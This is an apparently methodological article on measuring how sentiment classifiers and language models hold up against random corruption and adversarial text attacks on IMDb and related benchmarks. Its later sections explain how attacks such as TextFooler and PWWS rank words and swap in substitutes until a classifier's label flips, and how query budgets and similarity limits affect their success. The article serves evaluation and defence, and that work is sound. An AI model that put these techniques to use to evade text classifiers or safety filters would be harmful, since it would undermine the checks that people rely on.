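An accuracy of −1.79% is impossible, so at least one assumption behind the IMDb-Adv row is wrong. The transformer classified about 10,723 of 25,000 reviews correctly (42.89%). If half the reviews were clean and it classified 87.57% of those correctly, it would have got about 10,946 right without classifying any adversarial review correctly.

The transformer's accuracy on the clean half can therefore be at most 85.78%, and is lower if it got any adversarial review right. Accuracy on a random half of the clean reviews would practically never be that low, since 85.78% is more than eight standard deviations below the expected value. Perhaps the half wasn't random, or the proportions weren't quite equal. With 49% clean and 51% adversarial reviews, accuracy on the mixed set would be 42.9% if every attack succeeded. The figure could also come from another trained copy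 of the transformer, or be a misprint. The paper doesn't comment on it.

Other results in the same paper conflict with it much more strongly. Zhang and colleagues also tested rules for choosing a small sample of reviews, and reported the gap between each sample's accuracy and that of the whole set. On IMDb-Adv, at all four sample sizes, one rule chose only reviews that the transformer classified correctly. The reported gap from 100% was 31.19 points, so accuracy on the whole set must have been 68.81%. Random samples of 125 reviews contained an average of 39 errors, or 31.2%, which is consistent with this figure.

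The method works on the paper's adversarial digits. One rule selected only misclassified images, so its gap of 50.06 points should equal the accuracy on the whole set, and the published accuracy is 50.06%.

The same calculation also gives different figures from the published ones for other versions of IMDb. It gives a narrow range instead of a single value where the samples contained a few errors.

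| Test set | Published accuracy | Accuracy implied by the sampling results |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.57% | About 84.5% |
| IMDb-C | 74.99% | 72.1 to 73.2% |
| IMDb-Adv | 42.89% | 68.81% |
| IMDb-label | 88.02% | 77.6 to 78.8% |

The sampling results imply an accuracy of about 90% on a reversed label mix, with 20% positive and 80% negative reviews. The average accuracy across the two label mixes must equal accuracy on a balanced set. It is about 84%, close to the 84.5% in the first row, so the implied figures are consistent. They imply that the transformer is about 20 points less accurate on positive reviews than on negative ones, whereas the published figures imply nearly equal accuracy on both.

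The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used two trained copies of the transformer, one for the list of accuracies and another for the sampling experiments. That would explain most of the differences in the table, but not the 26-point gap on IMDb-Adv. They may have built the adversarial set twice, with attacks that succeeded far more often in one version. Until they explain the gap, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the transformer's accuracy on adversarial reviews. The IMDb-C figures are closer together. Accuracy is 84.5% on clean reviews and about 73% on the mixture, which implies roughly 61% on the corrupted half, so a loss of more than 20 points seems real.

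Mistakes in published IMDb results can go unnoticed for years. In 2019, Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported 97.42% accuracy, which was still the record when Zhang and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, found an error in how it had been computed. The correct figure was 93.68%, or 935 fewer reviews classified correctly. The original result's sampling margin of about 0.2 points did not account for this error, because a confidence interval covers chance variation and not mistakes in the evaluation.

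### What to report

Besides the settings needed to regenerate the corrupted text, a paper that gives accuracy on IMDb-C or a similar test set should include at least:

- the number of correct answers and the number of reviews, for the clean set and for each severity separately;
- the same counts for positive and negative reviews, since 64% accuracy could mean 64% on both classes or 95% on one and 33% on the other;
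- for any mixed set, the exact proportions, how the researchers chose each part, and the accuracy on each part;
- the number of training runs and of corruption seeds, with the spread of accuracy over each;
- for any summary score, the formula, the severities it covers and the reference model, if there is one.

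## Comparing classifiers and defences by corrupted accuracy

Suppose classifier A scores 78% on corrupted reviews and classifier B scores 75%. Before choosing A, a buyer should check whether both were tested on the same corrupted text, what each scored on clean text, how much the scores vary between training runs, and whether the three-point gap could be due to chance.

### Test files, clean accuracy and training runs

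The safest way to compare classifiers on IMDb-C is to generate the corrupted reviews once and run every classifier on the same files. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai and colleagues instead made 96 corrupted test sets for FastText and another 96 for the Bi-LSTM, so even the random edits may fall on different words for the two classifiers. They averaged over three random draws, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

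Clean accuracy matters because the more accurate classifier often has more points to lose. Deleting eight random words from each IMDb review lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 90.1% to 88.0% and FastText's from 87.3% to 86.3%. FastText looks more robust because it lost about half as many points, but a company choosing between them would care more that the Bi-LSTM was still more accurate.

The reviews that only the better classifier gets right are probably difficult ones, where a little corruption is enough to change the answer. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tests each model only on items it got right in clean form, so every model starts at 100%, but the stronger model is then tested on a harder set of items. Using only the reviews that all the classifiers got right avoids this but discards the hardest reviews. With a large collection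 of models, researchers can also use effective robustness, which compares a model's corrupted accuracy with the value predicted from its clean accuracy.

Results from a single training run can be misleading. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT with PIXEL, a language model that processes pictures of text instead of tokens. They trained PIXEL ten times on 24,000 film-review sentences from SST-2. Eight runs scored between 85.7% and 88.0% on clean sentences, but the other two scored about 68%. All ten had learned the training sentences almost perfectly. Anyone who trained PIXEL only once would have had a one-in-five chance of underrating its accuracy by almost 20 points.

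Giving every model the same amount of training can also be unfair. On natural language inference, PIXEL typically did best after 21 passes through the training data and BERT after three. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, corrected a similar mistake. An earlier version of the study trained two small neural networks for eight passes each and the other models until they stopped improving, and concluded that the two networks were the worst in every category. With a common stopping rule, the two networks gained about 1.5 points and did about as well as several simpler models.

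### A McNemar test on invented counts

Two classifiers tested on the same reviews will make many of the same mistakes. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by looking only at the reviews where one classifier is right and the other is wrong. Suppose A and B give these results on 1,000 corrupted reviews:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 710 | 70 |
| A wrong | 40 | 180 |

A has 780 right answers and B has 750. They differ on 110 reviews, of which A wins b = 70 and B wins c = 40. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of these reviews would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

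(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 110 = 8.2.

When two classifiers are equally accurate, values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time, and values of 8.2 or more occur about 0.4% of the time. The 95% margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 2.0 points, so A's lead is probably between one and five points.

A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of reviews would miss this difference, giving the gap a standard error of 1.9 points and a p-value of 0.11. But the paired test can't be calculated from the accuracies alone. If A alone had been right on 170 reviews and B alone on 140, they would still score 78% and 75%, but the statistic would be 900/310 = 2.9 and the p-value 0.09. Researchers should therefore publish each classifier's answer to every review, or at least b and c.

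When there are few disagreements, an exact calculation is better than the formula. With 12 wins against 4, the formula gives a p-value just under 0.05, while the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.08.

By the same reasoning, a comparison needs roughly 7.84 × s/g² reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g, where s is the share of reviews on which the classifiers disagree. For a gap of two points, that is about 1,200 reviews if they disagree on 6% and 3,900 if they disagree on 20%.

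McNemar's test compares the classifiers' accuracy on corrupted text, not how much accuracy each lost to corruption. Suppose A scored 88% and B 87% on the clean reviews, so the gap widened from one point to three under corruption. The widening can be tested by subtracting the change in B's result on each review from the change in A's, where a change is 1 if the result became right, −1 if it became wrong and 0 otherwise. If the difference is 1 for 100 reviews, −1 for 80 and 0 for the rest, it averages two points with a margin of error of 2.6. Because the margin is larger than the average, the evidence would show that A is more accurate on corrupted reviews but not that it is more robust.

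The test also assumes that the results are independent, so testers shouldn't pool results from the same reviews at several severities. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, where 3,822 texts were made from only 42 questions, so they repeated their main comparison with one result per question. For IMDb, the equivalent would be one result per film.

Comparing seven classifiers involves 21 pairs. If all seven were equally accurate, about one pair would still appear to differ at the 5% level, so the threshold has to be stricter. The test also does not account for variation between training runs.

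### Training on noisy text

The simplest defence is to add corrupted copies of the training reviews to the training set. This defence can look more effective than it is if the same program corrupts both the training and test reviews. A classifier trained on IMDb-C's synonyms could learn that "tantrum" often replaces "scene", which would help on IMDb-C but almost nowhere else.

To measure how much of the improvement is of this kind, a researcher could train on three of IMDb-C's four operators, test on the fourth, and repeat this for each operator. The comparison classifier should get the same number of training steps on clean text, since longer training may improve accuracy by itself.

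Some evidence suggests that training on one kind of noise also helps against other kinds. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how strongly noise disturbs a model. Training on either character noise or word noise reduced this measure from 0.30 to 0.17 for character noise and from 0.17 to 0.15 for word noise.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) got worse results with a much harder test in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. For each film-review sentence, a program tried every allowed one-letter edit until BERT's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of sentences that BERT still classified correctly.

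| Defence | No edits | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 |
| Training on random one-letter edits | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 57.7 | 41.0 |
| Off-the-shelf spelling corrector | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| Word recogniser with a second recogniser as backup | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
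| Word recogniser that replaces unknown words with "a" | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

Training on random edits helped a little against three of the four kinds of edit, but it lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0% when the program could choose among all four. Adversarial training, which adds edits that have already fooled the classifier, raised accuracy to 47.0%. These results don't rule out a benefit on IMDb-C, where the errors are random rather than chosen to do the most damage.

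Noisy training text may also contain wrong labels, because some of IMDb-C's edits reverse a review's sentiment. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares typos with wrong labels on Yelp reviews. Typos in the training text changed accuracy by less than half a point for all three models tested. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 9 to 37. One model, Llama-2, scored a point higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so differences of about a point may be chance. Low-severity corruption should reverse the sentiment of far fewer than 20% of reviews, so wrong training labels probably do little damage.

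### A spelling corrector in front of the classifier

A spelling corrector's results depend heavily on what share of the errors are non-words. On IMDb-C with equal operator weights, a perfect dictionary-based corrector would repair only the typos, leaving about 37.5% of the words changed at severity 0.5. If all edits are equally harmful, the transformer's score would probably rise from 75% to about 77%, based on the accuracies in the library's README, recovering two of the 12 points it had lost. On a test with only letter edits, the same corrector might recover almost all of the lost accuracy.

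A defence can also suit the details of a test, as Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser does. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, and the last row of the table shows no loss from swapped letters. The test edited only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and the recogniser had been trained on the same four kinds of edit. IMDb-C's typos can also change the first or last letter, so the recogniser would probably do worse on them.

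The best corrector for one kind of test may not be the best for another. The recogniser with a backup got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaces unknown words with "a". The second version still protected better against all four edits, because it turns many misspellings into the same word and so leaves the attacking program fewer options. Random errors are not chosen by an attacking program, so the more accurate recogniser might well do better against them.

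Correctors can also damage clean text. The last defence in the table lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited sentences by two points. On a paraphrase recognition task, it lowered accuracy by five points, partly because it changed correctly spelled names. A comparison should therefore include accuracy on clean text with the corrector switched on.

This recogniser may also have an unfair advantage on IMDb-C. Pruthi and colleagues trained the backup on 54,000 IMDb reviews, which may include some from the test set, and a corrector can restore a review more easily if it was trained on the clean version.

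### Character-level and pixel-based models

A classifier that works with letters can use what remains of a misspelled word. *TokSuite* (2025) finds that language models whose tokenisers keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to letter errors than those whose tokenisers use smaller units. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, character noise changed the token sequence between six and ten times as much as word noise at the same nominal level. Part of that difference may arise because one level is measured per letter and the other per word, since changing one letter in ten would damage about four in ten five-letter words.

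*KOMBO* (2026) reports the expected advantage in Korean for models that work with characters or parts of characters. As the typo rate rose from 0 to 40% on an inference task, their performance declined gradually, while models that used larger units were highly vulnerable.

Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite when a program searched for the worst edit. Accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-level network, but only from 79.2% to 58.6% for a similar word-level network. The word-level network treats most misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so trying more of them doesn't help the search. The character-level network receives a different input each time, which gives the search more chances to succeed. Character-level models can therefore do well on random typos but still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones.

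Models that read text as characters or pixels may also be less accurate on clean text. Tang and colleagues found that PIXEL loses much less accuracy to typos than BERT and can overtake it when typos are very common. But on clean SST-2 sentences PIXEL scored 85.9% and BERT 92.3%, so PIXEL is the better choice only if typos lower BERT's accuracy by over 6.4 points more than PIXEL's. On IMDb-C, a character-level model would have little advantage on most of the edits, such as replacing "scene" with "tantrum", because the letters of the new word give no clue to the original.

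### When the type of noise changes the ranking

Beskorovainyi's study of product names directly tested whether models keep the same ranking when the noise changes. The models had to decide whether a short name, as printed on a shop receipt, belongs to a given category. For each of six categories, including milk and beer, a program generated 700 matching names and 950 deliberately confusing names that don't match, such as "coconut milk" for milk. Beskorovainyi trained seven models on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, with five random splits per category, which gave 30 results for each model.

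The original noise affected 30% of the names. It cut off the ends of words, removed vowels, swapped letters and sometimes joined two words. Beskorovainyi then regenerated the names once with twice as much of this noise and once with word noise, which deleted or repeated whole words instead of changing letters. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring letters or words.

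| Model | Character noise, 30% of names | Character noise, 60% | Word noise, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on character 3–5-grams | 99.72 | 99.77 | 97.32 |
| Small neural network on single words | 97.69 | 96.78 | 96.53 |
| Logistic regression on word 1–2-grams | 96.71 | 95.31 | 96.76 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 96.61 | 95.15 | 96.75 |
| Logistic regression on word 1–3-grams | 96.47 | 95.23 | 96.83 |
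| Convolutional network | 96.23 | 94.80 | 96.29 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 95.74 | 94.15 | 96.29 |

Without noise, every model scored 100%, so the noise accounts for all the differences between them. The character model stayed first, but its lead over the word-based regressions fell from about three points to about half a point under word noise. The small neural network dropped from second place to fifth.

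The fall to fifth place is less certain than the loss of second place. Under character noise, the network beat each word-based regression in at least 23 of the 30 results. Under word noise, it was 0.2 to 0.3 points behind them, a smaller gap than one extra mistake in a test split would cause. Beskorovainyi calls these models indistinguishable, and doesn't use significance tests to decide such cases because the 30 results come from repeated splits of the same names and aren't independent.

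Unlike a corruption benchmark, the design added noise to the training names as well as the test names, so every model had the advantage of training on the same operators used in the test. In addition, 34% of the original test names appeared word for word in the training data. On the remaining names, the character model lost almost nothing and the word-based regressions lost about one point. Film reviews are far longer than product names, so the size of the changes may not carry over to IMDb-C.

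Even so, the result is a good reason to run IMDb-C's operators separately when comparing classifiers. A ranking on the mixture depends on how the operators are weighted. A buyer whose customers mostly make typos may also need a different classifier than a buyer whose customers rely on autocorrection.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review from a prompt that describes the task, without further training. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that GPT-4, given no examples, did better on clean sentiment text than a simple classifier trained on the full data. However, the published IMDb-C accuracies come from small transformers, and nobody seems to have published one for a current large model.

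The nearest evidence is in *Noise-Response Calibration*, which tested GPT-5-mini with 20 labelled examples in the prompt and five repetitions per severity. The corruption dropped words and made letter-level typing errors. A straight line fitted to the accuracies fell by the following amounts between severity 0 and severity 1:

| Dataset | Text | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Long film reviews, two classes | 21 |
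| Financial PhraseBank | Sentences from financial news | 37 |
| Yelp | Business reviews, five classes | 41 |
| SST-2 | Single sentences from film reviews, two classes | 42 |

Accuracy fell least on IMDb, and the greater length of its reviews explains this better than its number of classes. The study suggests that having two classes limited the drop because guessing still scores 50%, but SST-2 also has two classes and its accuracy fell twice as far.

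A straight line through the README's accuracies for the small IMDb-C transformer also falls by 21 points. The two tests use different edits and severity scales, so the equal drops don't show whether GPT-5-mini is more robust than the transformer. Comparing the models would require running both on the same files.

Ryu and colleagues tested four language models on a different task, deciding whether a passage supported one of two named people or neither. The table shows how often each model's answer changed when the researchers added noise at a level of 0.3, which they consider closest to real user text.

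| Model | Punctuation and capitals | Typos | Informal spelling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

These figures are the share of answers that changed, not accuracies, but they limit how far accuracy could have fallen. If only 1.7% of answers change, accuracy can't drop by more than 1.7 points. GPT-5.4's figures hardly depend on the type of noise, so some of its changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Running it twice on the clean passages would show how many answers change without any noise.

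Typos changed Llama's answer from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and in the other direction only twice. If noise similarly pushed a sentiment classifier towards one answer, most of the extra errors would be in one class, and overall accuracy would not show the imbalance.

Results on other tasks are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that typos in 10% of words barely affected the Qwen models on natural language inference. Even with typos in 70% of words, the OLMo models lost less than ten points. Adding more examples to the prompt did not make the models more robust. Romanou and colleagues report that typos and spacing errors lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as models with downloadable weights. When classifying sentiment in long reviews, a current model would probably lose only a few points at realistic typo rates.

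The wrong but real words in IMDb-C may cause more errors than typos do. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of a language model's grading of student answers more than typos or scanning errors did. The model sometimes marked an answer wrong because a synonym had changed the answer's meaning, and those decisions may well have been correct.

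Flipped labels also limit how well IMDb-C can measure a very good classifier. If 5% of labels have flipped, a model that judges 97% of the corrupted reviews correctly would score only 92.3%, and a perfect model would score 95%.

### Prompts and answers

Prompting a model involves choices, such as how to word the instructions, that a conventional classifier doesn't require. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) randomly changed the wording of prompts for science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell by 7% of its original value for GPT-5-nano, 22% for a Gemini model and 36% for Gemma-2-2B. A comparison on IMDb-C should therefore corrupt only the reviews, not the instructions, as Zhao and colleagues did with their typos.

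Testers should also try several reasonable prompts and report the spread in scores. If they use only the best prompt, they should choose it on training reviews, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the score. They should also use clean examples in the prompt or disclose that the examples are corrupted, since corrupted examples are a small form of noise training.

The program that extracts the model's answer can also affect the score. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the example of an SST-2 item that consists only of "i will be". Its label is positive, but a language model classified it as neutral, which is sensible but isn't one of the dataset's labels. Such answers may become more common as corruption removes the sentiment from a review.

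*Noise-Response Calibration* retries an invalid answer up to three times and then counts it as missing. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 corrupted reviews right and 250 wrong, and gives no valid answer for the other 50. Its accuracy is 70.0% if the missing answers count as errors and 73.7% if the tester leaves them out. If invalid answers are rare on clean text, leaving them out also makes the loss from corruption look smaller than it is.

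### Reviews that the model has already processed

The IMDb reviews have been public since 2011, so the training data of large language models may well include them, possibly with their labels. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, warn that overlap between training and test data can inflate benchmark scores. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so outsiders usually can't count the overlap as Beskorovainyi did for product names.

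If a model has memorised test reviews, its measured loss from corruption could be too small or too large. At severity 0.1, nine words in ten are intact, so the model might recognise a review of a famous film and recall the rating even if the opinion words have changed. Its corrupted accuracy would then be too high. But if recall depends on an exact sequence of words, corruption would prevent it. Only the clean score would then be inflated, and the model would look more fragile than it is.

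Testing on new reviews could show whether memorisation affects how much accuracy a model loses under corruption. A tester would collect film reviews written after the model's training data ends, label them by the same star-rating rule, corrupt them with the same settings and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on the old reviews. The test would need many reviews because the old and new ones can't be paired. If corruption turned 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the difference between the two drops would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points with 2,000 old and 2,000 new reviews. A smaller effect of memorisation could easily go unnoticed.

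## Measuring how often adversarial edits succeed

Unlike IMDb-C's program, an adversarial attack tests its edits on the classifier and keeps the ones that work, so its results show how the classifier performs against someone trying to fool it. Papers often print these results beside averages over random corruptions, although the attack searched for its edits.

### How an attack finds an error

TextFooler and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) both replace words with others of similar meaning. They use the classifier's probabilities but don't need its weights. A typical attack of this kind has four steps:

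1. It classifies the review and skips it if the answer is already wrong.
2. It deletes or hides each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the probability of the correct label falls.
3. It tries substitutes for the highest-ranked word and stops if one of them changes the label.
4. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowered the probability most and moves on to the next word.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes this loop with WordNet synonyms, starting with the most similar one. PWWS also uses WordNet, but it ranks words partly by how much damage each word's best substitute does. TextFooler chooses candidates with similar word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, and uses an automatic measure to reject those that change the sentence too much.

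Suppose a classifier gives "The cast works hard, but the story is dull and the ending made me angry" a 90% probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers this to 68% and deleting "angry" to 74%, while deleting any other word lowers it less. The attack tries "boring" (93%), "flat" (81%) and "muted" (62%) in place of "dull", and keeps "muted". It then tries "furious" (66%) and "cross" (41%) in place of "angry". "Cross" changes the label to positive, so the attack stops. It has run the classifier 21 times (21 queries), once for the original, 15 times for the deletions and five times for the substitutes.

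A search like this finds errors that IMDb-C's single random version of each review would usually miss. If a classifier errs on 1% of the permitted versions of a review, one random version has a 1% chance of causing an error, but 400 independent random versions have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one that does. If this were true of every review, the classifier would keep 99% of its correct answers under random corruption and almost none under attack.

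### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Let C be clean accuracy, A accuracy under attack and S the success rate, and suppose there are n reviews. The attack works on the nC reviews that the classifier got right and succeeds on SnC of them, which leaves nC(1 − S) correct. Dividing by n gives A = C(1 − S), so

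S = (C − A) / C.

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, attacked several classifiers trained on IMDb. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, from 93.3% to 23.7%. Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy gives (93.3 − 23.7)/93.3 = 74.6%, which is the success rate they report. The same formula holds for a BERT model in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), where a clean accuracy of 0.690 and a success rate of 0.470 give the published accuracy under attack of 0.366.

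The formula is useful for finding published results that don't fit it. For one defended version of BERT, Hou and colleagues report 93.2% accuracy on clean text, 26.2% accuracy under TextFooler, and an attack success rate of 69.2%, but the two accuracies imply a success rate of 71.9%. One of the three figures may be a misprint, or the clean accuracy may have been measured on a different set of reviews.

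The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. If an attack lowers classifier X from 95% to 38% and classifier Y from 80% to 36%, its success rate is 60% on X and 55% on Y. Y loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but X still gets more reviews right after the attack.

### Different attacks, different rankings

Hou and colleagues used two attacks besides TextFooler and PWWS. DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts letters in the most influential words. TextBugger combines letter edits with word substitutions. The table gives accuracy on IMDb in percent.

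| Classifier | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.3 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| ALBERT | 92.8 | 21.8 | 14.1 | 36.2 | 15.9 |
| DistilBERT | 90.9 | 14.9 | 4.3 | 18.8 | 9.6 |
| BERT with FreeLB | 93.0 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 40.9 | 42.0 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 93.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 28.7 |

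RoBERTa keeps more accuracy than BERT under TextFooler (by 11.9 points) and DeepWordBug (by 3.7), but less under PWWS (by 6.9) and TextBugger (by 1.9). If each attack ran on 1,000 reviews, the margin of error would be about four points for DeepWordBug and three for TextBugger, so those two gaps could be chance. The gaps under TextFooler and PWWS are too large to fall within the margin of error, so the more robust model differs between these two attacks even though both replace words with near-synonyms.

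RoBERTa's accuracy averages 22.3% across the four attacks, compared with 20.6% for BERT, but BERT would be ahead if TextFooler were left out. A stricter rule counts a review as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which limits RoBERTa to at most 9.4% and BERT to at most 11.3%. Their exact scores depend on how often the attacks succeed on the same reviews, which can't be worked out from the separate percentages.

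For the adversarial training in the last row, Hou and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts before each pass through the data, made with the same attack they later used in the test. This raised accuracy by 21.8 points under TextFooler but only 2.3 under PWWS. FreeLB, which shifts the word vectors slightly during training instead of replacing words, did far better under PWWS. The ranking of defences therefore also depends on the attack, so testing a defence with only one attack can't show that it is better in general.

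### Query budgets

Many attacks fail only because they run out of queries. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks under three query limits on a BERT model trained on IMDb. TextFooler and TextBugger had access to the model's probabilities, while five other attacks had access only to its labels. The table gives success rates.

| Queries per review | TextFooler | TextBugger | Label-only attacks |
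|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% | 87.3% |
| 700 | 66.0% | 69.8% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 93.3% |

TextFooler's success rate against the same model nearly doubles between the first and last rows. Reviews in this test average 215 words, and on a review of that length, deleting words one at a time to rank them can use half of a 400-query budget before the attack tries any substitute.

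Attacks with less information succeed more often. They begin by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, and only then put original words back. All five share this first stage, so they have the same success rate, but they differ greatly in how many words they leave changed. With 400 queries, HLA, the oldest, left 22.9% of the words changed, compared with 4.2% for Guo and colleagues' own attack, LBA.

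They then had GPT-4o classify the altered reviews. It agreed with the original label for 61.0% of HLA's reviews and 91.9% of LBA's. Both attacks had the same raw success rate against BERT, 87.3%. Multiplying this by the agreement rates shows that HLA fooled BERT while keeping a label GPT-4o could recognise in about 53% of cases, and LBA did so in about 80%.

These IMDb figures are also less precise than a sample of 500 would make them. Guo and colleagues describe sampling 500 reviews per dataset, but the published IMDb percentages all correspond to whole numbers of reviews only if the attacks ran on 268. With 268 reviews, the margin of error for a success rate of 66% is about six percentage points.

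### Similarity limits

An attack that may replace any word with any other will nearly always succeed, so researchers limit how far the new text can differ from the old. One such limit is a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its substitute, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate against ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, was 86.3% with a minimum of 0.3, 77.9% with 0.5 (Hou and colleagues' usual setting), and 15.1% with 0.9.

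Limits on the number of changed words also affect how effective a defence appears. Hou and colleagues' defence makes a transformer give less weight to words whose vectors differ sharply from the rest. This table shows ALBERT's accuracy under TextFooler, again on AG News.

| Maximum share of words changed | ALBERT | ALBERT with the defence | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 2.9 |
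| 20% | 49.4% | 54.2% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 49.7% | 15.2 |
| 40% | 25.7% | 48.9% | 23.2 |
| No limit | 20.6% | 48.9% | 28.3 |

The paper's summary gives the 28.3-point gain. Somebody worried about attackers who change one word in ten should expect about a tenth of that.

Automatic similarity limits don't guarantee that an edited review keeps its label, and people disagree with the original labels of many adversarial texts. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives examples from film reviews in which one attack replaced "tears" with "crying" and "mr" with "mister", while other attacks replaced the same words with "greed" and "love".

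Some attacks make a fixed number of changes instead. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, had PWWS replace 25 words in each IMDb review. They report a "fooling rate" (another name for the success rate) of 0.70 against a BERT model with 93.8% clean accuracy, which implies an accuracy under attack of about 28%. When they barred the attack from using any word that triggered a separate detector, the fooling rate fell to 0.19.

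### The reviews that count

A classifier can appear more accurate under attack than on clean text if the two accuracies are calculated on different sets of reviews. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that a small network trained with its method scored 79.4% on clean IMDb reviews and 92.3% under PSO, an attack that searches many combinations of substitutions at once. The second figure covers only reviews that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so it equals 1 − S, where S is the attack's success rate. Accuracy under attack is usually calculated over all the reviews, which gives 0.794 × 92.3% = 73.3%.

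The conversion reverses one of the paper's comparisons. An earlier method, GBM, scored 90.2% on clean reviews and 84.3% under PSO with the same type of network. If the same definition applies, the 84.3% is equivalent to 76.0% of all reviews, which is higher than the new method's 73.3%. GBM also scores higher after conversion under the other two attacks tested on this network. On the second type of network, whose clean accuracy hardly changed, the new method keeps its lead after conversion.

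Small samples also make success rates unreliable. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 100% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5. Clean accuracy was only 35% for BERT and Flan-T5 and 20% for RoBERTa. Seven successful attacks on BERT at 35% clean accuracy imply a test set of 20 texts, which leaves seven correctly classified texts to attack for Flan-T5 and four for RoBERTa. With no successes in four attempts, the true rate for RoBERTa could still be as high as 53%. The low clean accuracies also suggest that something was wrong with the models or their labels before the attacks.

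If a saved collection of adversarial examples contains only successful attacks, accuracy on it doesn't measure the robustness of the classifier that was attacked. That classifier will score 0% whether the attack succeeded on 5% of reviews or on 95%.

### Examples copied from one model to another

Researchers can search for adversarial edits separately on each model, or search on one model and test the same edited texts on others. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) made 12 versions of a short text about a company's poor finances, each with one word changed. Eleven versions fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. One text is far too little to rank models, but it shows why reusing edits found on one model usually makes the others look more robust than a new search on each would.

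In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of recent systems. They studied decision models, which take instructions and a text and return a choice or a score. They built the attacks on one of these models, Jev, then used the same attacks on five others. An attack counted as a success if it changed a correct answer. A stricter count also required two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to recover the original label from the altered text. The results are for 50 film-review sentences from SST-2.

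| Model | Success rate | Success rate with label check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% |

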